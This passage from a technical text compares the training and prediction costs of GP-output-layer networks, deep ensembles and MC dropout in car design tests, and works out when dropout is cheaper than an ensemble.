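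With large networks the dominant cost is usually running the network itself, and a GP that replaces only the output layer becomes the least demanding option. These are the requirements in Tangsali and colleagues' car tests, with the sampling error they calculate for the spread under ideal conditions:

| | GP-based | Deep ensemble | MC dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Networks to train and store | 1 | 5 | 1 |
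| Network evaluations per prediction | 1 | 5 | 20 |
| Sampling error of the spread | none | 35% | 16% |

Ebert and colleagues also found that the GP predicts faster than the ensemble. However, the GP-based method is more complicated to train because the network, kernel settings and inducing points have to be fitted together.

Whether an ensemble or MC dropout needs less computation depends on how many predictions the engineer wants. If training one network takes as much computation as C evaluations, then training and making q predictions takes the equivalent of 5C + 5q evaluations with the ensemble and C + 20q with MC dropout. Dropout therefore needs less computation until q reaches 4C/15. In the car tests, each network trained on 3,252 cars for 100 passes through the data. If a training step takes about as much computation as three evaluations, C is roughly 980,000 and the break-even point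 is about 260,000 predictions. A design study with a few thousand cars would therefore need much less computation with dropout, unless the engineer needs several training runs to find a suitable dropout rate.
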